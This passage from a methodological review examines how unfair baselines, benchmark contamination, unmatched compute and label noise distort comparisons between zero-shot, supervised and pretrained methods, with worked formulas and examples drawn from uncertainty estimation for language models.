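The DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baseline's scores, because developers had used different software for the mixed methods. With correct software, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, while the best published mixed method, SRFT, averaged 53.2. On three tests of science and general knowledge, SRFT was still ahead, by 62.5 to 59.9.

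SRFT's developers trained their supervised fine-tuning baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than other teams used, and with a larger batch. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced those settings, the baseline scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 under the other teams' settings. The better settings cut SRFT's lead over the baseline from 7.6 points to 2.1. The poor settings had therefore lowered the baseline's score about as much as the two bugs had.

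Limozin and colleagues could have biased the comparison against mixed methods, since their reruns of two of them scored below the published figures. But the corrected baseline also beat the published figures on the maths benchmarks. They tested only mathematics and two starting models, and couldn't confirm the fine-tuning set-up behind two of the five mixed methods. They also accept that a mixed method might help if it started from a properly fine-tuned model. Their results undermine the published comparisons but don't show that mixing the stages is useless.

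### Tuned supervised models against foundation models

The weak baseline in the reinforcement learning papers was an untrained or simply trained model, but in some scientific fields it has been an ordinary supervised model. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked whether foundation models do better than supervised models trained only on each task's data. Foundation models are large models pretrained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to many tasks. They found that many papers on new foundation models compared them only with other foundation models.

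The models for genomics and satellite images started as standard image-recognition networks, adapted to DNA sequences where necessary. An automatic search adjusted how many parts of the input each layer combines at once and how far apart those parts are. A second search chose the training settings. Both searches used only the task's own data, and the whole process never took much more computing than fine-tuning a foundation model.

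On 18 genomics tasks, the tuned networks averaged 0.761, above the best of ten foundation models at 0.725. Without tuning, the better of the two standard networks scored 0.694, below four of the foundation models. A paper that used this untuned network as its baseline could therefore have reported that pretraining helped.

On nine satellite-image tasks, the untuned network averaged 73.97, below all 11 pretrained models. Tuning raised its average to 77.85, ahead of eight of the 11 and less than a point behind the best, which averaged 78.80.

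For time series, such as records of electricity use, Xu and colleagues used autoregression, a much older method that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values. Earlier comparisons had included a related automatic method, Auto-ARIMA, but let it use only about the five latest values. Xu and colleagues let autoregression use up to 512. Autoregression's average error over 28 forecasting tasks was 0.551, compared with 0.896 for Auto-ARIMA and 0.538 for the best foundation model. The tuned autoregression had at most 513 parameters, while the best foundation model had five million. Most of the improvement over Auto-ARIMA came from the longer history, since a version that used it without further tuning had an error of 0.556.

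These results depend on whether the foundation models performed as well as they could. Xu and colleagues took the foundation models' genomics scores from published work and assumed that the developers had tried to show their models at their best. The team fine-tuned the satellite models itself, with some extra tuning, but got lower scores on existing benchmarks than the original papers reported. More effort on the foundation models might therefore widen their lead on satellite images or reverse the genomics result. The study covers models available in 2024, and newer ones may have overtaken the supervised methods.

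Supporters of foundation models often argue that pretraining helps most when labelled data are scarce. With only 20% of the training data, the supervised models lost their lead in genomics to two foundation models, but only one foundation model beat them in each of the other fields. Most of the foundation models had also trained on the task's data, so this was mainly a comparison of supervised methods with and without pretraining. Xu and colleagues also tested some zero-shot forecasters, which are given only the recent history of the series they predict. Autoregression fitted to that history was competitive with the open models over short periods, but not with Toto, a closed model.

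### Matching compute

Tuning and training use compute before a system goes into service, while other methods use more compute each time somebody asks a question. For example, a team could train a model to solve maths problems, or leave it untrained, sample eight answers to each problem and take the most common one. To compare the costs, let C be the one-time cost of each method, q its cost per question and N the number of questions. The total cost is C + qN. If the trained method has the higher one-time cost and the lower cost per question, it becomes cheaper after

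N* = (C_trained − C_sampling) / (q_sampling − q_trained) questions

Limozin and colleagues' shortest training run, which combined supervised fine-tuning with 50 steps of reinforcement learning, took 3.63 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. A model with seven billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter to generate each token. A 3,700-token answer, about the length at which their trained model's answers levelled off, therefore takes about 5.2 × 10¹³ operations (2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 3,700).

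Suppose the untrained model needs eight answers per question to reach the accuracy that the trained model reaches with one. The seven extra answers take 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per question, so after about 100,000 questions the extra sampling has used more compute than training would have. A researcher with 500 test questions should therefore sample, while a company that expects a million questions should train.

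The break-even point depends on answer length. If the untrained model writes 1,000 tokens per answer, eight answers take 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the break-even point rises to about 600,000 questions. If three answers of that length were enough to match the trained model, sampling would take less compute for any number of questions, because three short answers take fewer operations than one long one. Counting samples but not tokens would not show this effect.

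Matching training compute is simpler when both methods give one answer per question. The short run by Limozin and colleagues took less compute than the mixed methods LUFFY and ReLIFT, which used 6.65 × 10¹⁹ and 8.76 × 10¹⁹ operations. It still averaged 55.6 on the maths benchmarks, higher than any published mixed method. That is better evidence for the usual two-stage training than the score of 57.0, which came from a run with ten times as many steps of reinforcement learning. But these compute totals leave out tuning. A method that needed 20 full-length trials to find its settings would have taken 20 times as much compute to develop, although someone who reuses those settings wouldn't have to repeat the search.

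For detectors of wrong answers, labels usually cost more than training. A probe takes little compute to train, but the doctor's 500 labels in the earlier example cost $5,000. If a zero-shot detector has to sample ten extra answers per question at a tenth of a cent each, it costs one cent more per question than the probe. The savings would then cover the cost of the labels after 500,000 questions, even if the probe were no more accurate.

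## Whether pretraining data makes a zero-shot method supervised

None of these cost calculations includes the pretraining of the underlying model, because somebody else has usually paid for it. Pretraining also matters when counting labels, because a method that looks zero-shot has used labels if the pretraining data included labelled examples of the task. People outside the company that developed the model may not know how many such examples there were.

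### Four kinds of earlier exposure

A model's earlier training can include four kinds of data. The first is general text, such as books and web pages, which teaches the model language and facts. The second is unlabelled test inputs, which are the test's own texts or images without the answers. The third is labelled data from related tasks, such as the sentence pairs used to train Yin and colleagues' topic classifier. The fourth is labelled examples of the task itself, including the test's own answers.

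*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) distinguishes leaked test examples from leaked training examples of the same task. Leaked training examples don't reveal test answers, but the model has still learned the task from labels, so its result isn't zero-shot.

| Earlier exposure | Equal resources | Resources as used | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | Still zero-shot, but the rival should start from the same model | Still zero-shot | Score belongs at n = 0 |
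| Unlabelled test inputs | No labels used, but the rival should get the same inputs | Acceptable if users have all their inputs in advance | Score belongs at n = 0, with the inputs stated |
| Labelled data from related tasks | No task labels used, but the rival should get the same data | Acceptable if the benefit comes with the model | Score belongs at n = 0, with the data stated |
| Labelled examples of the task | Not zero-shot | Not zero-shot, and misleading for users with new tasks | True n is unknown, and so is the crossover |

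Only labelled examples of the task invalidate a zero-shot claim under all three views. Some practices are harder to classify. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects pretraining documents by comparing them with benchmark questions paired with their answers. A model could benefit from those answers even if it never trained on them, so they act as tuning labels.

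### Training on unlabelled test texts

The RAFT benchmark, on which Schick and Schütze tested PET, encourages entrants to train on its test texts without labels. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, examined whether this inflates scores. For each of 25 text-classification tasks, Dubey drew 50 to 500 test texts, the same number of other texts from the same source, and 50 or 100 labelled training examples. Two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, then had extra pretraining on either the test texts or the other texts. After that, Dubey trained them on the labelled examples and measured

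bias = average accuracy after pretraining on test texts − average accuracy after pretraining on other texts

Extra pretraining on the other texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the model and the number of examples. Replacing the other texts with the test texts changed accuracy by between −0.39 and +0.48 points, with no consistent direction. Training GPT-2 for twice as long made it overfit and lowered its accuracy by about the same amount with either set of texts.

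Dubey also ran a zero-shot version with a larger model, Mistral 7B, using no labelled examples. The extra pretraining used prompts that combined each text with instructions and the names of the possible classes. Pretraining on these prompts improved accuracy, but those containing test texts helped no more than the others.

These results come from repeating each comparison 20 to 100 times with fresh samples. Benchmarks often provide only one sample per task. When Dubey reanalysed the BERT and GPT-2 data under that condition, the chance of finding an apparently significant bias in either direction was 47%.

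The experiments didn't cover methods like PET, or cases where the test texts were already in a model's original pretraining data. Mistral 7B's pretraining data may have included some of the datasets, which could have hidden a bias. A comparison can also be misleading when only one model has been trained on a benchmark's texts. That model may gain several points on similar texts without getting better at anything else.

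### Why leaked labels are different

Unlabelled test texts mainly help a model learn what the task's texts are like, and other texts from the same source help about as much. Dubey's result doesn't apply to leaked labels, because a model can memorise them as the answers to particular test questions.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and a share s of the test questions leaked with their answers. Let b be the accuracy the model would have had on those questions without the leak. If it memorises all the leaked answers,

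measured accuracy = a + s × (1 − b)

With a = 0.70, s = 0.30 and b = 0.70, the measured accuracy is 0.79. If the leaked questions are harder, with b = 0.40, the measured accuracy is 0.88. In that case, accuracy would still be too high after removing the leaked questions, at (0.70 − 0.30 × 0.40) / 0.70, or about 0.83, because the remaining questions are easier than average.

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using pairs of language models that differed only in whether their training data included test examples. Discounting the questions that a model had probably memorised worked when the leaks were random, but not when hard questions were more likely to leak. Detectors reliably found test examples that appeared 64 or 256 times in the training data (AUROC of at least 0.98), but did little better than chance on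 those that appeared once (0.52 to 0.56). But a single copy probably raises the score less.

Wei and colleagues propose that developers add some test examples to the training data at known rates and use them to calibrate a detector. Ten examples were enough for the simple detectors, but only the model's developer can add them to the training data.

Some contamination detectors also flag harmless exposure to test data. In one of Dubey's experiments, a detector flagged a model that had trained on unlabelled test texts, even though its accuracy was not detectably inflated.

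There is direct evidence that benchmark answers have leaked into recent models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. OpenAI had one model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, yet the parameter appeared by name in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, but it didn't estimate how many points the leaks had added.

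### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers often compare a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Li and Flanigan did this with 12 early language models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, and 16 classification datasets. The models were more likely to beat the baseline of always guessing the most common class if a dataset was released before their training data were collected. On later datasets with no sign of contamination, they rarely beat it by a significant margin. Fine-tuned classifiers did about as well on newer datasets as on older ones, which suggests that the newer tasks weren't simply harder.

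Results for more recent models vary widely. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), every model with enough forecasting questions from before its cutoff was more accurate on those than on later ones, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and up to 26 for Claude Sonnet. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cutoff than on the full set of cases, by at most about four points. The full set includes the later cases, so the difference between earlier and later cases would be larger. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no significant difference on weekly verbal puzzles.

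A drop in scores after the cutoff may have causes other than leaked labels. News reports reveal the outcome of a forecasting question even if no labelled dataset leaks. A model's medical knowledge may be out of date, or later questions may be harder. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), three models scored higher overall on competition problems from before their cutoff, but for some competitions the pattern was mixed or reversed.

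The date can also be misleading. *WorldReasoner* (2026) treats a cutoff as only a rough guide to what a model has seen in training. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI received one dataset before its official release because the dataset's creators had tried it on GPT-3.

Whether accuracy drops after the cutoff can depend on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write multi-step questions based on maths and physics papers. Across eight models, average accuracy was 2.2 points higher on papers from after the cutoff. When the questions instead asked models to fill in words missing from the papers' abstracts, accuracy was 0.7 to 5.3 points lower after the cutoff for all six models tested. Rewriting the problems in a programming benchmark so that the same solutions still worked also removed a clear drop.

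The lack of a drop therefore doesn't show that a model hadn't seen the material. Zhang and colleagues checked this with 40 papers known to be in the training data of an open model, OLMo 2, by estimating which training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. Text and labels can also be hard to separate. For example, the original abstracts contain the answers to the fill-in-the-blank questions.

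Comparing two models with different training cutoffs on the same questions would help separate leakage from difficulty. Researchers could measure the later model's lead on questions dated between the two cutoffs, then subtract its lead on questions dated after both. If the two leads would otherwise be equal, the difference is the effect of seeing material from the intervening period. But this difference would still combine the effects of leaked labels and useful facts.

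A simpler solution is to use only new material. *BioStudyBench* (2026) takes its tasks from biomedical papers first made public after June 2026, the latest cutoff among the eight models it tests. It excludes 95 candidate papers because earlier versions had already appeared online. This protects the new test from leaks but doesn't show how much leaks inflated scores on older tests.

### Labelled data from related tasks

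Models can also gain an advantage from training on tasks similar to the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 language models on two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). They fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

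The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used 600,000 maths problems. After this, the newer models no longer had a significant lead, which suggests they had been ahead mainly because they had already trained on more data resembling the tests. Leaked answers are a less likely explanation, because on two other benchmarks the newer models led only when the researchers changed the questions to MMLU's multiple-choice format.

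Fine-tuning every model on related data makes their resources more equal, but it requires a large labelled dataset. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead used reinforcement learning that doesn't need one, and found that model rankings on two maths benchmarks then agreed more closely.

Aarab's BTZSC benchmark gives an idea of how much related labels can help a zero-shot classifier. It compares 38 models on 22 English datasets for classifying texts by topic, sentiment, intent or emotion. Most of the models are entailment classifiers (the type that Yin and colleagues built), embedding models, rerankers or instruction-tuned language models. Rerankers, originally built for search engines, score how relevant a label's description is to the text. Aarab left out probes trained on labelled examples, such as those in MTEB, because they don't show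 how well a model can classify without such examples.

| Type of model | Best model | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pretrained models | BERT-large | 0.30 |
| Entailment classifiers | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.60 |
| Embedding models | GTE-large | 0.62 |
| Instruction-tuned language models | Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 0.67 |
| Rerankers | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.72 |

DeBERTa-v3-large scored only 0.27 without entailment training. The method for choosing labels also changed, so training on labelled sentence pairs may not account for the whole 33-point gain. Still, the best entailment classifier depended heavily on labels from another task.

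Aarab avoided models whose documentation listed the benchmark's datasets as supervised training data, but acknowledged that undocumented overlap is possible. The model rankings were similar on eight MTEB classification tasks, but those tasks are also public, so the similarity doesn't rule out contamination.

### Unlabelled images or a pretrained model

Two methods can use the same task labels but differ greatly in pretraining. *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares semi-supervised methods, which also learn from unlabelled images, with versions of CLIP. The table shows accuracy for the best semi-supervised method, CLIP without task labels, and CLIP with PromptSRC, which learns better prompts from the labelled images.

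| Dataset and labels | Semi-supervised | CLIP, no task labels | CLIP with PromptSRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 88.6% | 79.3% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 95.7% | 79.3% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 55.7% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 77.4% | 46.0% | 70.1% |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 94.8% | 97.4% | 98.6% |

On ImageNet, CLIP with PromptSRC reached 74.0% using 2% of the labels, while the best semi-supervised method reached 71.5% using 10%. Lv and colleagues conclude that pretrained models usually perform better, except on low-resolution images or classes with unclear meanings. Shrinking STL-10 images from 96 pixels wide to 32, the width of CIFAR images, lowered the accuracy of CLIP without task labels from 97.4% to 83.4%.

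Pretraining also helped when some of the unlabelled images belonged to irrelevant classes. In one such test on CIFAR images, CLIP with PromptSRC scored 92.3%, while the best semi-supervised method scored 80.1%. CLIP doesn't use the unlabelled images, so irrelevant ones can't lower its accuracy.

Lv and colleagues call their comparison fair because it controls the number of labels. The comparison is useful for someone choosing between the two approaches, but it doesn't show which one learns more from each label. CLIP had already trained on a huge collection of images with captions, which often name what is in the picture, much as labels do. The semi-supervised results also came from an earlier paper and used different networks. Starting the semi-supervised methods from CLIP would better test what unlabelled images add.

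### Pretraining as a shared resource

If pretraining is a shared public resource, the supervised method should be able to use it too. Some researchers would say instead that pretraining doesn't need to be equal because it is shared. Its developer pays for it once, and many people can then use the model for many tasks. Few practitioners would train a model from scratch just to match a rival's pretraining. This is a good reason not to count the full cost of pretraining in a single comparison.

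In many comparisons, only the zero-shot method uses a large model. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), zero-shot language models did worse than models trained on the full labelled datasets for every task except sentiment. Where the supervised models won, their labels more than made up for any disadvantage in pretraining. The sentiment result is harder to interpret, because a larger model may simply be better. Web text can also contain something close to sentiment labels, since online reviews often come with star ratings.

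A zero-shot score can be lower than a supervised score even if leaked labels have raised it by ten points. The paper suggests that contamination may not be a serious concern because the zero-shot scores were mostly lower than the supervised ones, but those lower scores don't rule out serious contamination.

A zero-shot method's lead can almost disappear when the supervised method also uses a large model. In Iqbal and colleagues' test with 100 labels on CLINC150, the small supervised model DeBERTa was far behind the zero-shot model Jev, but the larger supervised model Qwen almost matched it. If they had tested only DeBERTa, readers could have credited the zero-shot approach with an advantage that came mostly from model size.

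Users don't all have the same access to pretrained models. A company may sell answers from its model without letting customers fine-tune it, and a hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside service. Pretraining may also bring little benefit. In genomics, Xu and colleagues found that tuned supervised networks beat specialised foundation models. Benchmark labels that leaked into the pretraining data also come with a model, but they don't help a user whose task is new.

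## Trained detectors and label-free scores in uncertainty estimation

Uncertainty estimation is the task of predicting whether a language model's answer is wrong. Label-free scores measure how unsure the model is, while trained detectors learn from answers marked right or wrong. Both usually start from the same language model, so their pretraining is equal. Published comparisons reach different conclusions about which works better, partly because they use different numbers of labels and samples for the two kinds of method.

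### Three label-free scores

The cheapest score uses the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

An answer made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they have more tokens, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which here gives a typical probability of 0.71 per token. The score can be computed from a single answer, but it mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that strongly favours Paris as the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

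Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested a version called P(True). The model sees several of its own sampled answers to a question, followed by its main answer, and chooses between "True" and "False". The score is the probability it gives to "True". The prompt also contained up to 20 earlier answers with the correct verdicts, so this version used up to 20 labels. Simpler versions just ask for a confidence level and need no labels.

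Farquhar and colleagues' own method, semantic entropy, has three steps. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a second language model. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a model answers a question about which protein a drug targets ten times. Six answers name one protein, three name another and one names a third. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. Grouping by exact wording could also give 2.30 for ten answers that all meant the same thing.

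This version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each group by its answers' token probabilities, and the two performed similarly. The grouping can go wrong, as in one case where it separated answers that gave only a year from those that gave the full date, which made correct answers look uncertain.

Semantic entropy also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because it is zero when all the sampled answers fall into one group. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often this happens on seven datasets. Among the questions that a model got wrong, the share with all sampled answers in one group ranged from 39% to 99%.

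Developers of label-free scores may still use labels for tuning. For a test on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues chose the model that compares meanings partly because it gave the highest AUROC on their training set.

### The supervised baseline in the semantic entropy papers

A trained detector can be a probe that reads the model's activations, or a classifier that takes several label-free scores as its inputs. Both often use logistic regression:

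chance that the answer is wrong = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K

The inputs s are activations or scores, and training on labelled answers sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe may have thousands of inputs, while a combination of scores may have fewer than 20.

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a probe, a logistic regression trained on the model's final hidden state using 400 questions from each dataset. Across five datasets and six models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for the probe and 0.698 for P(True). The probe did even worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another.

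In this comparison, the probe had access to labels, while semantic entropy used more compute. Semantic entropy required ten sampled answers, plus calls to a second model that compared their meanings. Grouping the answers takes nine comparisons, each in both directions, when all ten agree, and 45 when they all differ. The probe reads activations that the model has already computed.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) made a closer comparison, between two probes of the same kind trained on the same model's activations. One learned from labels of right and wrong answers, while the other learned to predict whether semantic entropy was high, which requires sampled answers during training but no correctness labels. On familiar datasets, the average gap between them was less than three points in either direction, depending on the model and answer length. On unfamiliar datasets,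 the probe trained without correctness labels was ahead by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Full semantic entropy did better than either probe there, but it required ten extra answers for every question.

Kossen and colleagues suggest that the probe trained on correctness labels may have learned patterns specific to its training data, such as which subjects the model is weak in. Noise in those labels may also have made them harder to learn.

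### Probes on unfamiliar questions

A different probe might have held up better, so Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes with different designs for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They kept the amount of training data constant while making it less and less like the test data. They measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a detector discards the ones it rates least reliable, on a scale where a random detector scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

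The table compares a simple probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B with the probability of the whole answer, which needs no training.

| Probe's training data | Probe, short answers | Probability, short answers | Probe, long answers | Probability, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
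| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

For short answers, a probe trained on labels from the same dataset did slightly better than the answer's probability, which needs no training, but a probe trained on labels from other datasets did worse. Stacey and colleagues tested 11 trained methods, some of which also used the answer's probability, on two models and all four kinds of unfamiliar data. Only one of the 88 results beat the answer's probability, by 0.59 to 0.57. For long answers, the answer's probability was no better than guessing, so labels from the same dataset helped far more.

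Probe design made a large difference. In the leave-one-dataset-out test on short answers, the middle-layer probe scored 0.46 and a similar probe on the top layer scored 0.26. Farquhar and colleagues' results from a single probe are therefore weak evidence about trained detectors in general. Stacey and colleagues also surveyed earlier papers on probes and found that 46% left out a strong label-free baseline and 61% left out a strong trained one.

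### Training a combination of scores

Combining label-free scores has worked better than reading activations directly. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested such combinations on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their nine datasets covered maths, factual questions, reading comprehension, programming and long factual answers. They merged the two programming datasets, which left eight tests per model, or 32 settings in all. In each setting, they split the data at random 25 times, training on 70% and testing on the rest.

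The best trained combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings. Simple combinations such as logistic regression often got most of their benefit from 100 to 200 labelled answers. Random forests, which average many decision trees, usually needed 300 to 500 but sometimes performed better. Long answers required more labelling than these counts suggest, because each contained about 32 claims and every claim needed its own label.

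Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single score by its results on the test set, which no user could do, and this favoured the label-free scores. The trained result was also the best of four kinds of classifier, but for short answers there were 17 single scores to choose from. The label-free scores therefore had more chances to benefit from luck, and the comparison probably understates the gain from training.

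Choosing a single score well also requires labels, which could instead be used to train a combination of scores. The choice of score can affect performance more than the training does. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the best score based on one answer's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.542, where 0.5 is chance. The best of all the scores reached 0.845, and the best trained combination reached 0.863. Using labels to choose a score could therefore raise AUROC by about 0.30, while training a combination might add only about 0.02 more.

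Averages over the 20 settings with short answers help to separate the value of labels from that of extra samples.

| Scores available | Best single score | Best trained combination |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Scores that need only text, mostly from ten samples | 0.758 | 0.787 |
| All scores | 0.788 | 0.819 |

Training added about three points when all the scores were available, but less than one when only the token probabilities of a single answer were available. The best single score from the full set beat the trained combination of token probabilities by six points. A team with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from sampling answers or asking the model to assess itself than from collecting labels.

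Adding the other scores to token probabilities raised the trained combination's performance by 15 points for the Gemini models and by three for the GPT models. Differences of a point or less between rows are not reliable, because in four settings the best of all the scores was slightly below the best of a subset, which couldn't happen if both were measured on the same data.

Chauhan and colleagues also trained combinations on one dataset and tested them on another from the same field, such as a second collection of maths problems. The trained combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 such transfers, tied in two and lost in three. It was never more than three points worse than a combination trained on the target dataset.

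This result is much better than the one Stacey and colleagues found for probes. The inputs may explain part of the difference, since each score already measures confidence and training only has to set its weight. But the transfers were also easier, because Chauhan and colleagues did not train on maths and test on factual questions, or train on one model's answers and test on another's.

### Why GPT-5.4 gave a different result

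Pawar and colleagues compared eight label-free scores with five trained detectors. On GPT-5.4, the label-free scores led on five of seven datasets and tied on one.

| Dataset | Labelled items | Best label-free score | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 200 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| Ambiguous questions | 198 | 0.670 | 0.649 |
| Financial summaries | 171 | 0.750 | 0.630 |
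| Multi-step questions | 199 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| Reading comprehension | 200 | 0.745 | 0.678 |
| Questions on long documents | 30 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 154 | 0.812 | 0.809 |

Several of these leads are tiny. On every dataset, the leading method's 95% confidence interval overlapped that of at least one competitor. The tie is based on 30 questions and depends on how the AUROC is calculated. Pawar and colleagues averaged the AUROC of five test groups, but pooling the predictions from all five puts the trained side ahead, 0.714 to 0.707.

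The table also compares winners chosen after the results were known, and the label-free side had more candidates. If a user had to choose one method in advance for all seven datasets, the best label-free choice would average 0.695 and the best trained choice 0.684. For GPT-4.1 mini, the same calculation gives 0.632 for label-free and 0.671 for trained. The GPT-5.4 results are the most favourable to label-free scores. Across all four models in the study, the two sides were nearly even, with trained detectors ahead in 13 comparisons, label-free scores ahead in 12, and one tie.

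Pawar and colleagues' trained detectors had far fewer labels than those in Chauhan and colleagues' main tests. Holding out a fifth of each dataset at a time left 24 to 160 training examples, while most of Chauhan and colleagues' short-answer tests allowed 700. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because Chauhan and colleagues found gains with as few as 100. Their combinations also had simpler inputs, whereas Pawar and colleagues' main trained detector started from dozens of token measurements and compressed them into at most 15 before fitting.

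The detectors that Pawar and colleagues trained also did not use the model's assessment of its own answer, which Chauhan and colleagues included. Pawar and colleagues used the same settings for every model on a given dataset, while Chauhan and colleagues tuned the classifiers on each training set.

Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4's commercial interface for the five most likely candidates for each token but received only one, so both the trained detectors and the label-free scores had less information than usual. With GPT-4.1 mini, going from one candidate to three raised the trained detectors from 0.634 to 0.741 on the finance and law questions. It also raised TopK, the leading label-free score on that dataset, from 0.621 to 0.721. TopK normally adds the uncertainty among the candidate tokens to the variation in confidence across the sampled answers. With GPT-5.4, it could use only the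 variation, but it still led on three datasets.

Label-free scores had their largest lead on financial summaries, with a version of semantic entropy that measures how similar answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups. This version scored 0.750 with GPT-5.4, but 0.468 with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.306 with Llama 3.3 70B. With Llama, it ranked the summaries in reverse, and a user without labels couldn't have known that.

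### Errors in the correctness labels

All these results depend on labels for which answers are right, and most of these labels come from software. A common method, ROUGE, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can be marked wrong.

If such errors were random, they would weaken every detector in the same way. Suppose half the answers are really wrong and a share e of each kind has the wrong label. A detector with a true AUROC of A would then have a measured value of

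measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (A − 0.5)

If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a true value of 0.85 is measured as 0.78, and a true value of 0.75 as 0.70. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the order stays the same.

The ranking of methods can change when labeling errors are related to something that a detector also measures. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) identifies answer length as one such factor. Longer answers have lower total probabilities, so they look more uncertain, and ROUGE also tends to score them lower. A correct long answer can therefore get both a high uncertainty score and a label of "incorrect".

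*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the effect by scoring the same detectors against two sets of labels, one from ROUGE and one from a language model that compared each answer with the reference. On a set of Google search questions answered by a Mistral model, the AUROC of a score based on average token probability fell from 0.852 with the ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the language model's labels. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell only from 0.836 to 0.729, so it went from slightly behind to well ahead. The paper reports the larger fall as 45.9% because it divides the loss by the lower score, but as a share of the ROUGE-based score the fall is 31%.

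The paper also compared both kinds of label with people's judgements of 200 answers. People judged only 40% of the answers that ROUGE labelled wrong to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that the language model labelled wrong. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both are probably more accurate on ordinary answers. Measures based only on answer length rivalled semantic entropy in the paper's tests.

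A trained detector can also learn the labeller's mistakes. If the same software labels the training and test sets, a detector that copies its errors gets credit for them, much as a supervised parser gains from learning its annotators' conventions. A label-free score can't learn these errors, although it may share a bias with the labeller by chance, such as one related to length. A trained detector can also benefit from quirks of the dataset. On Pawar and colleagues' reading-comprehension questions, where the correct answers are short, response length was the strongest clue to a mistake. A detector that learned this clue might fail on questions that need longer answers.

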